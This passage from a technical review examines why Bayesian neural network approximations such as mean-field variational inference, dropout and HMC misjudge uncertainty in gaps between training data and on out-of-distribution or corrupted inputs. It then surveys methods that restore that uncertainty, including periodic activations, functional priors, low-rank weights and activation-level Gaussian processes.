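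Depth made the failure less severe. With four layers, MFVI did about as well with chosen points as with random ones, but this was partly because its error with random points had doubled. MFVI still chose too many points far from the origin. Of the two approximations, only dropout with three layers clearly benefited from chosen points, which reduced its error by about 10%. Naval is a single dataset, selected because methods had failed on it, so the study explains a failure but can't show how common such failures are.

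### Holding out the middle of a dataset

Standard regression benchmarks pick their test points at random from the whole dataset, so nearly every test point has training points around it. Foong and colleagues designed a harder test in their workshop paper. They sorted the data by one input variable, held out the middle third as the test set, and trained on the two outer thirds. They repeated this for every input variable, which gave one split per variable.

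The design suits the mean-field theorem for one hidden layer. If the inputs are centred, the missing slab usually contains the plane where the sorted variable is zero, and the theorem limits the variance along lines perpendicular to this plane.

They scored each method by its average log-likelihood, the mean logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true outcomes. Confident errors lower this score sharply. If a prediction is off by 1, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gives the outcome a log density of −1.4, whereas one with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives it −48.6.

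With random test points, MFVI and the linearised Laplace approximation did best. With the middle third held out, the results depended on the dataset. On the power, protein and wine datasets, even an ordinary network with a single setting of its weights was competitive with the Bayesian methods, so holding out a region does not always make the task hard. On the Naval and energy datasets, the ordinary network scored dozens or hundreds of units below linearised Laplace, and MFVI did similarly badly. Only linearised Laplace did well on the random splits and also avoided very low scores when the middle third was held out.

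The networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 units. Two layers are enough for a good mean-field approximation to exist, but training did not find one that avoided these errors. On the random splits alone, MFVI would have ranked among the best methods.

### "In between" in high dimensions

With one input, a point is between two others if it lies on the segment joining them. The natural extension to many inputs is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. Foong and colleagues note that this hull may occupy little volume in high dimensions, so it is unclear whether their theorems matter there.

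A simple model shows how much the geometry changes. Every input has $d$ independent coordinates, each a standard Gaussian, so a new point lies at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from the origin. The projection of each training point onto the line from the origin through the new point is a standard Gaussian number. If the largest projection is below $\sqrt d$, no weighted average of training points can equal the new point, so the new point is outside the hull.

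An image from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, and $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55, whereas the largest of 50,000 standard Gaussian numbers is typically a little over 4. So in this model practically every new point is outside the hull, including ordinary ones. Points inside the hull are unusual, since the midpoint between two training points is only about 39 from the origin, while nearly all data points are between 53 and 58 from it. There is thus a gap between almost any two points, and being in a gap no longer distinguishes one region from another.

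This would happen even in 14 dimensions if the coordinates were independent. A new point would be about 3.7 from the origin, while the largest projection of 55 labelled points onto its direction would typically be about 2.3. The problem doesn't arise with Naval because its inputs vary mostly along one direction. "In between" is therefore still meaningful when the data lie close to a line or another low-dimensional set, however many variables describe each point.

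Pixels in real images are strongly correlated, so images have far fewer than 3,072 effective dimensions. There may be a gap between two kinds of image, but it does not necessarily lie along the straight line between them. The midpoint of two photographs is a double exposure, which a classifier will rarely be given. Image tests therefore use sets of other images, and they cannot show whether those images lie between the training data or outside them.

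### Exact inference on handwritten digits

Even with exact inference, a familiar image can get a higher uncertainty than an unfamiliar one. D'Angelo and Henning also compared individual images in their exact GP test on digits and clothing, which used 1,000 training images for each pair of digits. With the one-layer ReLU kernel, the most uncertain test digit had a much higher posterior standard deviation than the least uncertain clothing image.

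This is compatible with the AUROC of 0.995 that they report for the same kind of kernel. At that score, one in 200 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image is still in the wrong order, and here they compared the extremes. A detector that does well on average can therefore still make a confident prediction on an unfamiliar image.

They also mapped the uncertainty over flat slices through the space of images. The point of lowest uncertainty on a slice was not always a realistic digit, probably in part because of the prior. Under a ReLU kernel, prior uncertainty is lowest at the origin, which here is the all-black image, so dim images start with less uncertainty than bright ones. The clothing images contain more bright pixels on average than the digits, so part of the high AUROC may reflect brightness rather than unfamiliarity.

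### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on photographs

The largest attempt at accurate inference for an image classifier is the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues. They used a 20-layer network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images, and drew 720 samples from three chains. This took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the training data. On ordinary test images, the samples' averaged predictions were more accurate than those of an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks.

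The score for OOD detection was the probability of the most likely class. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, HMC had an AUROC of 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853. When they were house numbers from SVHN, HMC had 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. A specialised detector that measures distances in a network's hidden layers had 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on SVHN. HMC's much better inference therefore gave only a small gain over the ensemble, and HMC was still far behind the specialised detector on SVHN, supposedly the easier task.

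The same networks did badly on corrupted photographs. Izmailov and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. HMC did worst of the methods they compared, and at high intensities even a single ordinary network did better. This was true for log-likelihood as well as accuracy, so lower confidence did not make up for the errors.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, a follow-up study by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), explains much of this result. Covariate shift means that the inputs change after training while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC was 44% accurate and an ordinary network was 69% accurate, although HMC was more accurate by over five percentage points on clean images.

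Their explanation starts with pixels that never change. The corners of MNIST images are always black, with value zero. The weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the data contain no information about it. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior:

$$p(w_i\mid\mathcal{D}) = p(w_i).$$

Each sampled network has a different random weight for that pixel. When noise brightens the corner of a test image, these weights add random amounts to the inputs of the hidden units. Ordinary training with a Gaussian prior instead pushes the unused weight to zero, where the prior density is highest, so the corner doesn't affect the network's output.

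With ReLU units, the random effects change the average over samples, whereas in a linear model they would cancel. Suppose a unit's total input is −1, so its output is 0. If random weights add an amount with mean zero and standard deviation 3, the average output rises to 0.76.

The argument applies to any linear pattern that all the training images share. In a fully connected network, the posterior keeps the prior's variance in every direction of the input space in which the training images do not vary. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, the relevant patterns are those within small patches. To test the explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST test images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. HMC's accuracy fell, while the ordinary network's barely changed. With noise along the 50 directions of greatest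 variation, the two were similarly robust.

### Why cruder approximations cope better with corruption

Corrupted images degrade the performance of MFVI and dropout less than that of HMC. Izmailov and colleagues attribute dropout's robustness to its similarity to ordinary training, which sets unused weights to zero.

For MFVI, a case with two pixels shows one way in which independence can help. Suppose that the two pixels always have equal values in the training images, and that the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ connect them to a hidden unit. The data can determine the sum $w_1+w_2$ but say nothing about the difference. If each weight has prior variance $\alpha^2$, the exact posterior leaves the difference with a variance of $2\alpha^2$. A mean-field approximation has

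$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1-w_2) = \mathrm{Var}(w_1)+\mathrm{Var}(w_2) = \mathrm{Var}(w_1+w_2),$$

so it cannot be certain of the sum without also being certain of the difference. If corruption makes the two pixels unequal, the exact posterior gives widely varying predictions and MFVI does not. The missing correlations that cause overconfidence in a gap can therefore make predictions more accurate on corrupted images.

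The same protection does not apply to a pixel that is always zero. The ELBO is highest when the pixel's weight keeps its prior distribution, as it does in the exact posterior. In the HMC study, however, MFVI started from the weights of a trained ordinary network, which may have kept it close to that network's behaviour.

Staying accurate on corrupted images and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different goals. Random weights on unused pixels make the sampled networks disagree on an unfamiliar image. Detection requires this disagreement, whereas a robust classifier requires the networks to agree on the right answer. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the data cannot determine this answer outside their own range, so it has to come from the prior.

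HMC may also not represent the exact posterior on unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues found agreement between chains on ordinary test images. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that the chains agreed on 90% of CIFAR-10 test images but on fewer than 60% of images in certain other datasets. For some types of image corruption, the chains' accuracies differed by up to eight percentage points, much more than the variation within a chain. The proof about unused weights doesn't depend on the sampler, but the exact scores on unfamiliar images do.

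### Bayesian scores with small training sets

BNNs might be most useful when training data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared MFVI with ordinary networks trained on at most 5,000 images. For MNIST, the unfamiliar images were clothing, characters from other writing systems, and letters in various fonts. For CIFAR-10, they were house numbers, scenes, textures and CIFAR-100 photographs.

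They used two standard measures of uncertainty. The entropy of the average prediction is high whenever that prediction is spread over several classes. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual sampled networks:

$$I = \mathcal{H}\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathcal{H}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big].$$

Unlike entropy, mutual information isolates epistemic uncertainty. If every sampled network gives two classes equal probability, the entropy is high but the mutual information is zero. If half the networks are certain of one class and half of the other, both measures are high. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four sets of unfamiliar images.

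| Training images | Ordinary network: entropy | MFVI: entropy | MFVI: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.687 |

On MNIST, the MFVI network was far better than the ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar images. It also classified better when data were scarce, with an accuracy of 92.6% after training on 500 images, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary network. Better classification cannot explain the whole gap in detection, because with 5,000 images the accuracies were close (97.9% and 97.0%) but the difference in AUROC was still large. However, the ordinary network was a weak baseline. With 500 training images, it had an AUROC of 0.145 on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, so it was usually more confident about them than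 about digits.

On CIFAR-10, both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. MFVI's advantage with entropy shrank to less than 0.01, and mutual information did much worse than entropy. On textures, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.564, close to chance, compared with 0.969 for entropy. The textures were detectable from how each sampled network spread its prediction across classes, and disagreement between the networks hardly helped. Raina and Schmah suspect that their choice of prior caused this.

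Some of their best results came from averaging each class's raw score over the sampled networks and taking the highest average as a measure of familiarity, which ignores disagreement between the networks. This gave the best average AUROC on CIFAR-10, 0.926, compared with 0.907 for the same score from an ordinary network. A Bayesian network can thus detect unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one because averaging improves its predictions, even if its epistemic uncertainty is a poor guide.

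### Correlated weights in large networks

Farquhar and colleagues used large image classifiers to test whether deep networks need correlated weights. On CIFAR-100, they used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights the network passes through late in training. They compared a version that keeps some of the correlations between weights with one that keeps none. They found no visible difference in log-likelihood or accuracy at any depth they tried, but they warn that the approximation is too rough for this to be strong evidence.

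For ImageNet, they collected published results. In the table, a lower negative log-likelihood is better. Calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Network | Method | Weights | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | Independent | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | Correlated | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
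| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | Independent | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | Correlated | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | Independent | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | Correlated | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

The accuracies in each pair are close, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that correlations matter much less in large models. The calibration errors give less clear evidence. In both SWAG comparisons, keeping some correlations at least halved the error. In the ResNet-18 comparison, Noisy K-FAC, which keeps some correlations, had a higher error than VOGN, but the two are different training algorithms, so the correlations may not be the cause.

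None of these numbers measures uncertainty in gaps, because all three measures depend only on predictions for test images from the same source as the training images. MFVI also scored well on the regression datasets until Foong and colleagues held out the middle third of the data. SWAG keeps correlations in only a few directions, so a tie between its two versions does not rule out a benefit from a full covariance matrix.

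### What OOD benchmarks measure

An OOD benchmark combines a set of familiar inputs with a set of unfamiliar ones and asks how well a score separates them. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible score for this task has been known since 1933. By a lemma of Neyman and Pearson, it is the ratio of the two input densities:

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)}.$$

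Here $p_{\mathrm{id}}$ is the density of the familiar inputs and $p_{\mathrm{ood}}$ is the density of the unfamiliar ones. The ratio doesn't involve the outcomes $y$ or the function the network has to learn. It depends on which unfamiliar inputs the benchmark's designers chose.

If the familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian, the value $x=-4$ hardly ever occurs among them. Whether the best detector flags it still depends on the unfamiliar inputs. If those have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density at −4 is about $7\times10^{-8}$, and the best detector treats −4 as familiar. If they have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the ratio is about 400, and the best detector flags it. A benchmark score therefore applies only to the pair of datasets it was measured on.

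Epistemic uncertainty estimates something else, which Paplhám and colleagues call regret: the part of the expected error that a predictor with perfect knowledge of the true relation would avoid. In regression with squared error, the regret at $x$ is the squared difference between the prediction and the true mean. If $\mu(x)$ is the average prediction of a BNN, the posterior's estimate of this regret is

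$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big[(\mu(x)-f_\theta(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big(f_\theta(x)\big),$$

which is the epistemic variance. In classification, when the error measure is the negative log-likelihood, the corresponding estimate is mutual information.

The two quantities can differ completely. For example, if the function is truly periodic and the prior is too, an input many periods away from the data has almost no regret, but a detector should still flag it. Adding training data also reduces epistemic uncertainty but doesn't change the density ratio.

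To test whether the difference matters in practice, Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods, including dropout, ensembles and a last-layer Laplace approximation. Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities, which ordinary datasets do not contain. The researchers therefore used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the share who chose each label as its true probability. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. DCIC is a collection of image datasets from fields such as microscopy, and APPA-REAL contains photographs of people with guesses of their ages.

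They ranked the methods on each task and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Where the table has two numbers, the first is for unfamiliar images similar to the training images, and the second is for very different ones.

| Data | Regret and OOD detection | Regret and active learning | OOD detection and active learning |
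|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.35 |
| DCIC (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 / 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.21 / 0.31 |

Repeating the regret test on CIFAR-10H with different random seeds gave rankings with a correlation of 0.93, so noise does not explain the low correlations on that dataset. A method that detects unfamiliar images well may therefore not estimate its own avoidable error well. The study used one network architecture for each dataset, and labels from a few people only approximate the true probabilities.

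Poor active learning alone is weak evidence of poor epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which images to label, which is equivalent to using a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty. On DCIC, this worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. The best point to label is the one that most improves the retrained model across all inputs, and correcting a large error at one unusual input may do little to improve predictions elsewhere. The Naval study is stronger evidence because the GP succeeded with the same selection rule, and because the clusters that MFVI ignored were the ones where its variance should have been higher.

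Regret in these experiments does not test predictions in gaps in the training data either, because the images with repeated labels resemble the training images. Holding out the middle of a dataset is a more direct test, because it scores predictions inside the gap. For images, a comparable test would need repeated labels for a kind of image that the researchers had removed from the training set.

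## Methods designed to restore uncertainty away from the data

To restore uncertainty in a region without data, a method has to change the cause of the overconfidence, which may be the model and prior, the approximating family, or the objective that selects an approximation from that family. Fixing one cause can leave another in place. For example, a network with a better prior can still be overconfident in a gap if MFVI approximates its posterior.

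### Periodic activations in practice

An infinitely wide layer of periodic units can have a stationary kernel whose correlations fade with distance, so its uncertainty returns to the prior level outside the data. Meronen and colleagues tested whether this also happens in finite networks by running HMC on networks with only 30 hidden units, using a two-class problem with two-dimensional inputs. The predictions reverted to the prior outside the data, much as they do in the infinite-width limit.

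SWAG and block-wise Laplace approximations take less computation, but they often estimated the uncertainty about the hidden biases inaccurately, and the networks needed many more units. Those for classifying handwritten digits had 2,000 units in the periodic layer. The networks probably needed more units because a layer with $K$ fixed hidden units has only $K$ unknown output weights, which $K$ noise-free observations generally determine, leaving no uncertainty about the function anywhere. Uncertainty about each unit's frequency and phase prevents this, but only if the approximation captures it.

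Training was also less stable with periodic activations. On one regression dataset, a network with periodic ReLU units had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.74 ± 0.73, compared with 0.38 ± 0.03 for ordinary ReLU units. On most of the other datasets, periodic networks did as well as or better than ReLU networks. Some SWAG runs with a combined sine and cosine activation diverged. The regression tests used random splits of the data, so they do not measure uncertainty in gaps.

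Meronen and colleagues trained networks on upright digits and then rotated the test images. ReLU networks stayed overconfident. The mean confidence of the stationary networks fell to about 0.55, but their accuracy fell below 0.2, so they were still far too confident. Replacing the Laplace approximation with a single trained setting of the weights gave almost the same results. The lower confidence therefore came mostly from the functions the networks had learned, not from disagreement between sampled networks.

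The networks in the next test were trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD score was the variance of their predicted class probabilities. The table shows the AUROC for two sets of unfamiliar images.

| Activation in the last hidden layer | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.974 | 0.961 |
| Radial-basis (locally stationary) | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Sine, squared exponential prior | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| Matérn (locally stationary) | 0.973 | 0.983 |
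| Sine, Matérn prior | 0.965 | 0.981 |

The periodic networks were better than ReLU networks at detecting house numbers but worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, and they had no clear advantage over the locally stationary networks. Meronen and colleagues argue that CIFAR-100 is a poor test because its images closely resemble the training images. They used the CIFAR-10 test images to choose the learning rate for SWAG, which may have raised all the scores.

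Only the last hidden layer used periodic activation functions. Its inputs came from a pre-trained network with fixed weights, so stationarity applied to the extracted features, not to the images. If the pre-trained network produces nearly the same features for an unfamiliar image as for a training image, a stationary last layer will assign almost the same uncertainty to both.

### Activations trained to match a Gaussian process

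A computer can search for an activation function that reproduces any chosen kernel, so there is no need to derive one for each kernel. In *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024) do this for networks with one wide hidden layer. Their activation function is a tiny neural network, typically with five units, which they train together with the prior variances of the weights before using any outcomes.

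At each training step, they draw a set of inputs and sample functions from the BNN prior and the target GP. They then compare the means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$ of the function values at those inputs:

$$D = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

This is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians. For a single input and equal means, it is the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

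Sendera and colleagues tested their network on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data, measuring how far its HMC posterior was from the exact GP posterior in the gap. Their network was closer than every version they tried of an earlier method by Tran and colleagues, which tunes the weight priors of deeper networks and leaves the activation fixed. It also had a lower prediction error on test data (0.20 versus about 0.25), but its negative log-likelihood was slightly worse (0.30 versus about 0.25).

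A second comparison shows how much the inference method matters. On a classification problem with two inputs, Sendera and colleagues measured the average difference between each network's mean predictions and those of a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, including in regions without data.

| Activation | Inference | Difference from the GP |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | HMC | 0.21–0.23 |
| Derived Matérn activation | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.24 |
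| Derived Matérn activation | HMC | 0.07–0.14 |
| Trained activation | HMC | 0.03–0.06 |

The ranges cover different prior variances and, for the trained activation, different training inputs. The Matérn activation with dropout was no closer to the GP than ReLU with HMC. The dropout result came from separate code, so other details may have differed, but a suitable activation doesn't guarantee suitable predictions.

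Sendera and colleagues warn that the BNN prior matches the GP only over the inputs used to train the activation. When they trained it on inputs between −3 and 3 and then shifted the range, the BNN prior moved away from the GP. This effect can be large. For example, if $\sigma_m=30$ in the kernel of radial-basis units, the prior variance at $x=3$ is 99% of its value at the origin, which is almost indistinguishable from a stationary prior, but at $x=60$ it is 2% of that value.

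To extend the match, they use a trainable periodic activation, a sum of five sines and five cosines with adjustable frequencies and amplitudes. If the hidden biases are widely spread, each frequency contributes approximately a squared exponential kernel with its own length scale, and a sum of these kernels can approximate many other stationary kernels. With the periodic activation, the match held when they shifted the input range.

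The right uncertainty in a gap also depends on the length scale, which users rarely know in advance. Sendera and colleagues therefore train a second network that converts a length scale into the matching activation and prior variances. In one test, maximising the marginal likelihood selected a length scale of 1.65 for the BNN and 1.84 for the GP. On a dataset of electricity use with about two million rows, their method with a flexible variational approximation had a slightly lower test error than a standard approximate GP, but this test did not assess performance in gaps separately.

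### Priors over functions and the region where they apply

Functional variational BNNs, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2019, change both the prior and the training objective. The user specifies a prior $p(f)$ over functions, such as a GP, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big),$$

where $q(f)$ is the distribution over functions implied by the approximate posterior of the weights. This might help deeper networks, because it does not penalise precise weights as long as the resulting functions are plausible.

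Sendera and colleagues note that later work found this objective to be ill-defined. At more than $P$ inputs, the possible outputs of a network with $P$ weights form only a $P$-dimensional set. A GP with the squared exponential kernel gives that set zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. Practical versions compare the two distributions at a limited number of inputs.

The approximating family also limits these methods, because a new objective cannot produce a variance that the family does not contain. In *Activation-Level Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Morales-Álvarez, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2021) fitted a functional BNN with one hidden layer of 25 units to two clusters of points. Its mean predictions returned to the average of the data outside the clusters, as its prior required, but its uncertainty did not rise properly in the gap, because it still used independent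 Gaussians for its weights.

They also tried functional BNNs with more layers on the Energy and Naval datasets, with the middle third held out. These networks were again severely overconfident. Good mean-field approximations exist for networks with two hidden layers, so the mean-field family alone cannot explain the overconfidence of the deeper networks. Training with the functional objective evidently did not find such an approximation.

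The ridgelet prior, which Matsubara and colleagues proposed in 2021, also starts from a GP but converts it into a prior on the weights. It uses the ridgelet transform, which finds the output weights that make a one-layer network reproduce a given function. Unlike the infinite-width results, it has error bounds for finite networks.

A simpler construction places copies of the triangle $t(x)$, which three ReLU units can form, at every whole number from −3 to 3 and makes their heights jointly Gaussian, with the squared exponential kernel as their covariance. At these whole numbers, the network's prior is exactly the GP's, so its posterior variance given noise-free observations at −1 and +1 is also the same: 0.35 at the midpoint and 0.98 at $x=3$. The main limitation is that every function is zero at $x=4$ and beyond, so the variance there is also zero.

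D'Angelo and Henning raise this objection in general terms. They argue that a prior on weights can encode desirable properties of functions, but that current methods do this only over a region specified in advance. OOD inputs may lie outside this region, and nobody knows beforehand where they will be.

The objection is strongest for inputs far from the data. The region is easier to choose for a gap between clusters, because a box around all the training inputs also contains the gap. With one or two input variables, a method can match the prior to a GP throughout that box. With 14 variables, as in Naval, even a grid of ten points per variable would have $10^{14}$ points, so a practical method must leave most of the box unchecked.

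Periodic activations offer another reply to D'Angelo and Henning's objection, because they can give a network a stationary prior. Such a prior has the same form everywhere, so matching it over a limited range can be enough to determine how it behaves elsewhere. The objection therefore applies to priors fitted region by region, but not to every prior on a network. The modeller still has to decide whether stationarity is a reasonable assumption about the problem.

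### Correlations from low-rank weights

To change the approximating family, a method can introduce correlations between weights without storing a full covariance matrix. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as a product of two narrower ones:

$$W = AB^\top, \qquad W_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} A_{ik}B_{jk}.$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $A$ and $B$ together have $r(m+n)$ entries. The method gives each entry an independent Gaussian and fits these Gaussians by variational inference. For a 128-by-128 matrix with $r=15$, it fits 3,840 means and 3,840 variances, compared with 16,384 of each under ordinary MFVI.

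Two weights in the same row share entries of $A$, so they can be correlated:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{ij'}) = \sum_{k=1}^{r}\mathrm{Var}(A_{ik})\,\mathbb{E}[B_{jk}]\,\mathbb{E}[B_{j'k}], \qquad j\neq j'.$$

Using the product is equivalent to inserting a narrow layer without an activation function into a mean-field network, so Farquhar and colleagues' results on products of weight matrices apply.

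Such correlations can produce in-between uncertainty even with one hidden layer. Factorising the output weights lets three ReLU units have output weights of $z$, $-2z$ and $z$. This combination gives variance in a gap and none at the observations on either side, although training may not find it.

Toure and Stephens tested their method on three standard OOD problems. A network trained to predict deaths among adults in intensive care received the records of newborns, one trained to predict air pollution in Beijing received data from Guangzhou, and one trained to classify film reviews received news articles. The table shows the AUROC and its variation between runs.

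| Unfamiliar inputs | Low-rank | MFVI | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 0.802 ± 0.018 | 0.770 ± 0.051 | 0.738 ± 0.061 |
| Guangzhou | 0.710 ± 0.021 | 0.492 ± 0.039 | 0.730 ± 0.029 |
| News articles | 0.640 ± 0.028 | 0.622 ± 0.019 | 0.657 ± 0.009 |

The low-rank networks' gain over MFVI was large on air pollution, where MFVI did no better than chance. On the other two problems, the gain was about the size of the variation between runs. The low-rank networks also had far fewer trainable parameters, with 1.5 million in the text classifier compared with 19.8 million for MFVI.

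These results do not show that the correlations caused the improvement, because the low-rank form also restricts the mean weights and changes the prior. They also do not show whether the error bars widen in a gap in the training data.

### Varying only what the data leave undetermined

A more direct way to obtain the necessary correlations is to vary the weights only in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. The simplest example is again a straight line, $f(x)=a+bx$, with two weights and one data point. Suppose that training on the observation $f(1)=2$ gives $a=b=1$. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount leaves $f(1)$ unchanged, so the method puts all its uncertainty in that direction:

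$$a = 1+\frac{z}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = 1-\frac{z}{\sqrt2}, \qquad f(x) = 1+x+\frac{z(1-x)}{\sqrt2},$$

where $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the prediction is $(1-x)^2/2$, which is zero only at the observation.

A second observation at $x=-1$ would determine the line. Adding a third weight $c$, to give $f(x)=a+bx+cx^2$, leaves one direction free again, because raising $a$ and lowering $c$ by the same amount changes neither $f(-1)$ nor $f(1)$. The variance becomes $(1-x^2)^2/2$, which is zero at both observations and 0.5 midway between them. In-between uncertainty appears because the model has more weights than observations, as large neural networks often do.

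For a network, the method first replaces the trained function with its linearisation. Let each row of the matrix $J$ contain the gradient of one training prediction with respect to the weights. If the rows are linearly independent and the prior variance is $\sigma_0^2$, the covariance of the weights is

$$\Sigma = \sigma_0^2\big(I-J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}J\big).$$

The matrix in brackets removes every component that would change a training prediction. With $g(x)$ as the gradient at input $x$, the variance at a new input is

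$$g(x_*)^\top\Sigma\,g(x_*) = \sigma_0^2\big(k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top K^{-1}k_*\big), \qquad k(x,x')=g(x)^\top g(x').$$

This is the formula for a GP with noise-free observations and a kernel from the trained network. It is also the limit of the full-covariance linearised Laplace approximation as the noise goes to zero. That approximation showed in-between uncertainty in Foong and colleagues' sine-wave experiment, which supports this approach for small networks.

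The covariance matrix of a big network is too large to store, but sampling from it does not require storing it. The method starts with a random change to the weights and removes the part that affects predictions on the first batch of training data, then the part that affects predictions on the second, and so on. Repeated cycles through the batches converge to a change that affects none of the training predictions.

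The guarantee at the training points applies to the linearised network. Using the sampled weights in the original network can change its training predictions, especially when $\sigma_0^2$ is large. The linearised network's training predictions cannot be used to choose $\sigma_0^2$, because their variance is zero for every value of it. The choice does not affect a detector that only ranks inputs by their variance, but it does affect the width of the error bars.

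### Uncertainty in the activations

Morales-Álvarez and colleagues avoid a distribution over weights altogether. They train a single setting of the weights and make each unit's activation function uncertain, giving it a one-dimensional GP as its prior. One of their kernels is triangular:

$$k(a,a') = \gamma\max\!\Big(1-\frac{|a-a'|}{\ell},\,0\Big).$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two values of the unit's total input, $\ell$ is a length scale and $\gamma$ is the prior variance. Like ReLU, this kernel produces piecewise-linear functions.

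To keep the computation manageable, each activation has a small set of inducing points, which are values of the total input at which the method stores a joint Gaussian over the activation's output. Let $K_z$ be the matrix of kernel values between these points, $k_a$ the vector of kernel values between them and a new total input $a$, and $S$ the stored covariance. The variance of the activation at $a$ is

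$$k(a,a)-k_a^\top K_z^{-1}(K_z-S)K_z^{-1}k_a.$$

When $S$ is zero, this is again the noise-free GP formula. The activations of different units are independent, but each activation's outputs remain correlated with each other.

Suppose a network has one input and a single unit whose incoming weight is 1, with $\gamma=1$ and $\ell=2$. If the data determine the activation at −1 and +1, the variance is 0.5 at the midpoint and returns to its prior value of 1 at $x=3$. The limits for mean-field ReLU networks do not apply because the activation is not a fixed function.

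On the two-cluster problem where the functional BNN failed, the new method had wide error bars between the clusters and beyond them, using only five inducing points for each of its 25 activations. On Energy and Naval, with the middle third held out, it also avoided the extreme errors of MFVI and functional BNNs, most clearly with the triangular kernel. On Naval, the average negative log-likelihood of the failing methods reached the order of 1,000. For a Gaussian prediction, 1,000 means the true outcome is about 45 standard deviations from the mean.

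The new method's improvement did not come from more accurate predictions, since all the methods had typical errors of about 0.02 to 0.03 on Naval. The outcomes lie between 0.95 and 1, so always predicting 0.975 would never be off by more than 0.025. None of the networks therefore predicted the missing region well, but with uncertain activations the error bars were wide enough to reflect this. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues report no extreme failures on four other datasets split in the same way.

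These are the most direct tests of gaps in real data for any method here. They do not show that the error bars had the correct width, because there was no exact posterior to compare them with. The exact posterior of an ordinary BNN would not be the right reference, because the model had changed.

Fixed weights also limit what the method can detect. Each first-layer activation depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs. For example, a network with two inputs and a single unit with weights 1 and 0 gives the same prediction and variance at $(1,0)$ and $(1,100)$, even if all the training data are near the first point. More units make this less likely, but training chooses their weights to fit the data, which contain no information about directions in which the training inputs do not vary.
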